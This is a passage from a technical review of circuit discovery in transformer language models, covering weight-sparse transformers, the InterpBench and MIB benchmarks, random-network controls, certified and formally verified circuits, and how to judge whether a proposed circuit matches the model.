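Circuits could recur because models share training data or architecture, but that wouldn't make the circuits artefacts. If repetitive text leads most transformers to learn induction heads, those heads are still real parts of the models, though we shouldn't expect them in models trained or built differently. Şahin and colleagues' model had fewer induction heads because its training rewarded copying less. In *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), models with a built-in copying component had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, and were better at copying. The Pythia models share both data and architecture, so Tigges and colleagues couldn't tell whether their results would hold for other model families.

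A model's circuits don't necessarily stay in place when it is trained further with a different objective. Kong and colleagues compared two 7-billion-parameter models with versions that other researchers had trained further as diffusion models, which fill in masked words in any order. The top 1,000 edges before and after this training had overlaps of 0.19 and 0.09 on IOI, and 0.01 and 0.03 on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. Low overlap can be misleading, but the computation for Countdown also moved to much earlier layers. In one pair of models, its average position shifted from layer 16.5 to layer 4.8.

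Recurrence is weaker evidence if the discovery method produces it, as may have happened with the components that Li and Subramani saw recur early in training. A standard test for a type of head can also find that type in every model without showing that the models rely on it. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found a head with an induction score of at least 0.87 in all eight small models, where about 0.01 would be expected by chance. Ablating the top head significantly reduced copying in three of the models, but the effect was weak or not significant in the GPT-2 family. Other heads may have compensated, since the experiment removed only one.

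Heads that pass the same test may also use different circuits. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that some GPT-2 induction heads don't match the preceding token. Instead, an earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head then attends to the next position.

### Transformers trained to have small circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to have small circuits, instead of searching for them in ordinary models. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept over the first half of training, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron can read from and write to only a few places, which discourages the model from spreading a concept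 over many neurons.

Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they learned a mask that kept as few nodes as possible while reaching a target loss. They mean-ablated the rest, setting each node to its average activation over the training data. The nodes were much smaller than heads, as small as single neurons and single channels within a head, and every nonzero weight between two nodes counted as an edge.

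At the same task loss, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense (ordinary) model with the same training loss. Knocking out the circuits severely damaged performance, so they were necessary as well as sufficient.

Part of the 16-fold difference may come from counting edges. In a dense model, nearly every weight is nonzero, so ten nodes that feed ten others have about 100 edges, even if only ten of those edges matter. The replication in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* counted nodes instead. The sparse models still had smaller circuits on two tasks, but on a third, only two of the sparse models did, and by a smaller margin.

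The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal as a key, so the last token attends to the opening mark. The head copies the second neuron's signal as a value, which determines which mark the model writes. The circuit's main components have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this task uses 9 of them.

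### Predicting a model's mistakes

A second circuit, which determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two, led to predictions about the whole model. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head detects whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list.

Suppose each open bracket counts as 1, every other token counts as 0, and the model closes two brackets when the average is above 0.15 and one when it is below. A ten-token flat list with one open bracket averages 0.1, and a ten-token nested list with two averages 0.2, so the model closes both correctly. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens without more open brackets, the average falls to 0.05, and the model should wrongly close only one bracket. If a code comment before the flat list contains stray open brackets, the average should rise, and the model should wrongly close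 two.

Gao and colleagues found both mistakes in the sparse model, and also found the long-list mistake in dense models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence than another faithfulness score because it comes from running the intact model on new prompts, so ablation can't have created the effect.

Circuits from the same kind of pruning can also mispredict the full model's behaviour. The replication used prompts of the form "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the model should continue with the pronoun for the first person. During pruning, the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by outputting the pronoun for the gender opposite to the second person's. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of those circuits almost always failed when both people had the same gender. On those same-gender prompts, the full model gave the right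 pronoun an average probability of 0.81.

Pruning can also make circuits look too small, because the model's final rescaling amplifies their output, as it does in self-repair. When the replication fixed the rescaling at its full-model value, circuits had to be much larger to reach a given loss.

### What about ordinary models?

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability. At a fixed total size, making the weights sparser makes the circuits smaller but the model less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also chose the three circuits they explained in detail because those circuits seemed simple.

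Their results show that a transformer can do simple tasks through very small circuits when training strongly favours them. They don't show that ordinary training produces such circuits, and the larger circuits in their dense models suggest that it often doesn't, at least when the units are neurons and channels. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) provides similar evidence, since it finds explanations for many single weights in sparse models but not in dense ones. Researchers writing on the Transformer Circuits Thread, an interpretability research site, describe one possible reason. In dense models, large weights can connect components that never interact on real text, so a strong connection doesn't always mean the model uses it.

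*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that in dense models, circuits made of ordinary MLP neurons can be as sparse as those made of sparse autoencoder features. Researchers may therefore be able to find fairly small circuits without retraining the model, though a sparse circuit isn't necessarily easy to understand.

Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried this change across the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. The dense model therefore has a direction that controls which mark it writes, but the experiment doesn't show that an equally small circuit computes this signal. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect.

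The long-list mistake in dense models is similarly inconclusive. Those models may also average over brackets, but other ways of counting could also get worse on long lists. To test for averaging, researchers could look in a dense model for a signal that shrinks in proportion to the length of the text, then restore it to its original strength and see whether the model closes the list correctly.

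## What would count as validating a circuit

Nobody knows the true circuit for IOI in GPT-2 small, so researchers can't check a proposed circuit against it. Instead, they can test discovery methods on models with built-in circuits, run the same search on random networks, or prove that a circuit stays the same under certain changes. Some would settle for a circuit that is useful.

### Models with built-in circuits

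Researchers know the circuits in models compiled with Tracr, including two that Shi and colleagues tested, but these models are very unlike trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most of the weights and activations in compiled models are zero, and none of the features are in superposition. A discovery method might do well on such a model only because the model contains so little besides the circuit.

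InterpBench is a collection of 86 small transformers designed to be more realistic. Gupta and colleagues took known circuits, nearly all from Tracr programs, and assigned each step to particular heads and MLP layers in a new transformer. They then trained the transformer to meet three requirements:

- It gives the right answers.
- Copying in a step's signal from another input changes the answer exactly as it would in the known circuit.
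- Copying in a signal from another input anywhere outside the circuit leaves the answer unchanged.

Earlier training of this kind lacked the last requirement, so a network could compute $3x + 2$ correctly and pass every swap inside the circuit even though components outside it also affected the output. Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main models until swaps inside and outside the circuit gave the expected answer every time on validation data.

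In a comparison of discovery methods on these models, ACDC clearly beat a method that keeps or removes whole nodes ($p \approx 0.0004$), EAP-IG was competitive with ACDC, and EAP did poorly. Such results show that a method can find a circuit when one exists, but they don't show that ordinary models contain one.

### The MIB benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced a benchmark that mostly uses ordinary models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks are IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and the ARC science questions. A discovery method ranks the edges, and the benchmark tests circuits with the top 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and so on, up to the whole model. If $f(C_k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the edges, the two main scores are

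$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

Higher is better for CPR, even above 1, and lower is better for CMD. MIB also includes one model built to contain a known IOI circuit. The score for that model is AUROC, the probability that a random edge from the true circuit ranks above a random edge from outside it.

| How the method ranks edges | AUROC, built model | CMD, IOI in GPT-2 small | CMD, IOI in Qwen-2.5 | CMD, hard ARC in Llama-3.1 |
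|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Ablating each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | Not run |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG does best overall. The method that ablates each edge, which EAP and EAP-IG only approximate, has the best CMD score on GPT-2 small. Surprisingly, its AUROC is far below chance on the model with the known circuit. They note that they ran this slow method on fewer examples, and that it measures each edge alone. But too few examples would normally push the AUROC towards 0.5, not far below it. Whatever the cause, a good CMD score on one model doesn't guarantee that a method finds the true edges in another.

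CMD is also a poor measure of small circuits, because each range of sizes counts in proportion to its width. Circuits with less than 10% of the edges account for only a tenth of the score. If a method's circuits recovered nothing at any tested size up to 5% of the edges but matched the model perfectly from 10% upwards, its CMD would be only about 0.07. In GPT-2 small, 5% is more than 1,600 edges, while Geng and colleagues count 963 in the published IOI circuit.

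Later work has improved some of the scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on MIB. One team dropped edges whose estimated effect changed sign between resamples of the data. Its CMD for IOI in GPT-2 small was 0.02, slightly better than EAP-IG's 0.03, but its CMD for the colour questions in Llama was 0.45, worse than EAP-IG's 0.14. Another team averaged the rankings of four methods and reached a CPR of 2.43 for IOI in GPT-2 small. Circuits that matched the model at every size would score 1, so the winning circuits favoured the right name far more strongly than the model does.

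In 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reported that RelP had the best CMD on three of five Llama tasks and the second best on the other two. *Slaying the Hydra* compared its own method with MAttr on 12 combinations of model and task. MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because of overshoot, but its average CMD was 0.92, compared with 0.24 for the new method. Choosing by CPR alone would therefore have favored the method whose circuits resemble the model much less.

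MIB separately tests claims about what a model's signals represent, using interchange interventions, which replace a signal with its value from another input. Distributed alignment search (DAS) did best. In Llama's best layer, intervening on the signal that DAS identified as the position of the right answer to easy ARC questions had the predicted effect 84% of the time. The figure was 65% for the carried digit in two-digit addition. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons.

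### Do built models resemble trained ones?

Gupta and colleagues tested this by training ordinary models on 11 of the same tasks. They ablated the nodes that ACDC rejected at various thresholds and tracked how accuracy changed. InterpBench models behaved more like the ordinary ones than Tracr models did.

These models are still simpler than language models. Each performs a single task, so it has too few features for superposition. Training also penalises any effect that components outside the circuit have on the answer, which discourages backups like those in GPT-2 small. These models are therefore designed to have the localisation that is in doubt for circuits in language models.

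Results from Geng and colleagues suggest that built models are easier. EAP-IG's circuits matched at least 99.7% of answers, on average, in each of ten InterpBench models. On the four tasks with published circuits, its average scores ranged from 34.5% on Docstring to 99.7% on Greater-Than. Among pairs of discovered circuits, the worse one scored higher on faithfulness under resampling in 8.7% of pairs from built models and 18.0% of pairs from the other models. The tasks also differ, so realism may not explain the whole gap.

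Even when the correct circuit is known, the wrong one can score higher on faithfulness. In one InterpBench model, Geng and colleagues compared the known circuit with altered versions of the same size. Under zero ablation, the worse circuit scored higher in 72% of comparisons, and in those cases it matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average. Under resampling, the worse circuit scored higher in only 1% of comparisons.

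### Reproducing the model's mistakes

Even without a known circuit for comparison, researchers can check whether a proposed circuit makes the same mistakes as the model. Zhang, Geng and colleagues did this for IOI and several other tasks in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026). GPT-2 small chose the wrong name in only 225 of 26,000 IOI sentences, so its mistakes barely affect an average score.

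Under mean ablation, the published IOI circuit and circuits from three discovery methods matched 97.3% to 99.5% of the model's right answers, but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its wrong ones. Choosing between the two names at random would match half of the wrong answers. The circuits therefore tend to correct the model's mistakes, which makes them worse explanations of the model even though they do the task better.

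Models often make mistakes when they are nearly undecided, and a small disturbance can flip these answers. Zhang and colleagues allowed for this by comparing the wrong answers with right answers on which the model was equally undecided. For IOI, circuits still matched the model less often on the wrong answers. For hard ARC questions in Llama, that gap disappeared in a circuit with 2% of the edges, which matched 54.9% of the wrong answers and 46.7% of these right ones.

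They also searched for what the IOI circuit was missing. Adding 63 combinations of head and token position raised the share of the model's mistakes that the circuit reproduced on new sentences from 14.2% to 75.1%, and lowered its agreement on right answers by only 0.41 points. This was better than adding random heads or biasing the circuit towards the repeated name. The comparison with a bias matters because a bias alone can reproduce many errors without explaining any. Zhang and colleagues regard error reproduction as necessary but not sufficient, since a circuit can reach the same wrong answer as the model by a different route.

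### Random networks as a control

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. Interpretability methods can similarly produce plausible results on networks with random weights. The paper collects reports of this for maps of which inputs matter, probes (classifiers trained to read information from activations), sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and causal abstraction. The evidence for circuit searches comes from the toy networks of Méloux and colleagues.

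The paper's own experiments are on probes. Probes on each layer of BERT, an older language model, predicted the sentiment of film reviews much better than chance. But no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Someone who compared the probes only with chance would have concluded that the information came from BERT's training, even though random weights also preserve it.

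A test for a circuit could run as follows:

1. Fix the task, the discovery method, the circuit size and the score.
2. Run the search on the trained model and record the circuit's score.
3. Randomise the model's weights, repeat the entire search, and record the new circuit's score. Do this 100 times.
4. Count the random networks whose circuits score at least as well. If there are three, the p-value is $(1+3)/(1+100)$, or 0.04.

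A random network has almost no preference between "Mary" and "John", so scoring a subgraph as a percentage of the full network's logit difference would mean dividing by nearly zero. One could instead reward both searches for finding subgraphs that give the right name, whatever the full network does. The pruning experiment with nonsense targets was a similar control, and it found circuits for a behaviour the model lacked.

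Fully random weights may also be too weak a control, because a trained model has many general language abilities that could help a search. The paper therefore suggests other controls, such as randomising only some layers or using a partly trained model. For IOI, a checkpoint from just before the model learns the task would be a strict control. If the search did as well on that checkpoint, the circuit would probably reflect those general abilities. If it did much worse, later training must have added something that the search relies on, though many different circuits might still fit.

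### Certifying a circuit against changes in the data

*Certified Circuits* works with any discovery method. It runs the method 1,000 times, each time after deleting each prompt from the full dataset with probability $p_{\text{del}}$. It includes an edge in the circuit if the edge appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs, with some allowance for sampling error, and excludes it if it is absent from more than that share. Otherwise the procedure abstains, which also leaves the edge out.

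Now suppose someone replaces $r$ of the prompts. In a share $p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$ of the runs, the deletions happen to remove all the replaced prompts, and the search sees the same data as before. The edge's share of the vote can therefore fall by at most $1 - p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$. It keeps its majority if

$$\tau - \big(1 - p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}\big) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}, \quad\text{or}\quad r \le \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}}$$

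For IOI in GPT-2 small, the paper used 100 prompts with $p_{\text{del}} = 0.95$ and $\tau = 0.9$, which allows nine changes.

According to the theorem, an edge's place in the circuit can't change within this limit, but the proof shows only that the majority can't flip. After nine changes, an edge's share of the vote could drop from 0.90 to 0.53. The edge would still have a majority, but the procedure would abstain and leave it out of the circuit.

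The guarantee of up to 50 changes for Greater-Than needs even more care. With 100 prompts and $p_{\text{del}} = 0.99$, each run keeps one prompt on average, and about 37% of runs keep none. An edge can therefore get 90% of the votes only if the search includes it in some runs with no prompts. If the procedure excludes empty runs, the formula for the guarantee no longer applies as it stands.

In practice, voting seems to remove unnecessary edges. For IOI, the certified circuit reached perfect accuracy with 12.9% of the edges, while EAP-IG alone needed 30%. For Greater-Than, the certified circuit needed 1% and EAP-IG alone needed 4%. The certified IOI circuit still has about 4,200 edges, more than four times as many as the published one.

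This kind of certificate covers only stability, so a search that always returned the same wrong edges would pass. The guarantee also assumes a fixed discovery method and type of ablation, although changing either can alter the circuit too.

### Proving that a circuit matches the model

To prove that a circuit is input-robust, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* joins a copy of it to the full network so that both receive the same input. A verifier program then tries to prove that their outputs stay within a set tolerance of each other for every input in a given region. The circuit search removes a component only if the proof still succeeds without it.

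On a network that recognises handwritten digits, an ordinary search tested circuits on sampled images, and only 19.2% of the circuits it found remained valid across the whole region around those images. All the circuits from the verified search remained valid, and they were only slightly larger, averaging 15.8 neurons compared with 12.6. But the verified search took about ten minutes to find each circuit, while the ordinary search took less than a second. On a network that classifies small photographs, the verified search took about 50 minutes per circuit.

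The method can also keep the image fixed and test the circuit with every replacement signal the network could produce for inputs in the region. On the digits, only 58.0% of circuits found with zero ablation and 55.7% of those found with mean ablation passed this test. The test partly addresses the objection that a faithfulness score depends on which replacement signals researchers choose.

All the networks in these experiments were small vision models, and current verifiers can't handle large language models. Text is also harder to cover than images because a slightly altered vector for "Mary" usually doesn't stand for any word, whereas a slightly altered photograph is still a photograph. A useful guarantee for IOI would have to cover something like every name on a list.

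### How hard is it to find the smallest circuit?

The circuit hypothesis is about small circuits, so validating a circuit may include showing that it is as small as possible. Removing components one at a time can't show this. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* gives an example in which one component carries the right answer and two others carry identical signals that cancel each other out. Removing either of those two breaks the circuit because nothing cancels the remaining signal, but the circuit still works if both are removed.

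Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, prove that many versions of the search for a circuit are computationally intractable, and that many of these are intractable even to approximate. Finding a circuit with at least one component whose removal would break it is a much weaker goal, but a manageable one. The number of tests it takes grows only with the logarithm of the network's size.

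These are worst-case results, so finding the smallest IOI circuit in GPT-2 small may still be feasible. But they make a failed search for a smaller circuit weak evidence that none exists.

### Is a useful circuit enough?

One response to these difficulties is to stop looking for the true circuit and judge an explanation by whether it helps people predict and control the model. Realists hold instead that a network runs a particular algorithm, and that an explanation is correct only if it describes that algorithm.

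*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* leans towards the first view and illustrates the issue with a tiny model whose input is 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Under zero ablation, A alone reproduces the model perfectly, and so does B alone. Preferring the smaller circuit doesn't decide between them, because they are the same size.

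Interventions can distinguish the three circuits. If the input is 0 and a researcher sets A to 1, the model outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, so only the circuit with both components predicts every result. Any of the three is enough for predicting the output on ordinary inputs, but a researcher who plans to intervene needs the full circuit.

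Pragmatists and realists about circuits disagree less in practice than they seem to, because both need to test a wider range of interventions. A pragmatist has to say which predictions and interventions a circuit should get right, and a realist needs evidence that rules out rival circuits. In a large model, though, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between rival circuits.

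A claim that a circuit is useful also needs a control. If a circuit helps researchers predict a model's mistakes, they should check whether a simpler method, or a circuit from a random network, would have done as well. The bracket-counting circuit in the weight-sparse model did well by the pragmatic standard because it led to correct predictions about new prompts.

Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind, one of the main interpretability teams, announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that they had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where they could measure progress on concrete tasks.

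This is a judgement about where research effort will be productive, not a test of circuits. A team that believed every ability had a small circuit could reasonably make the same choice if finding and checking each one took too long.
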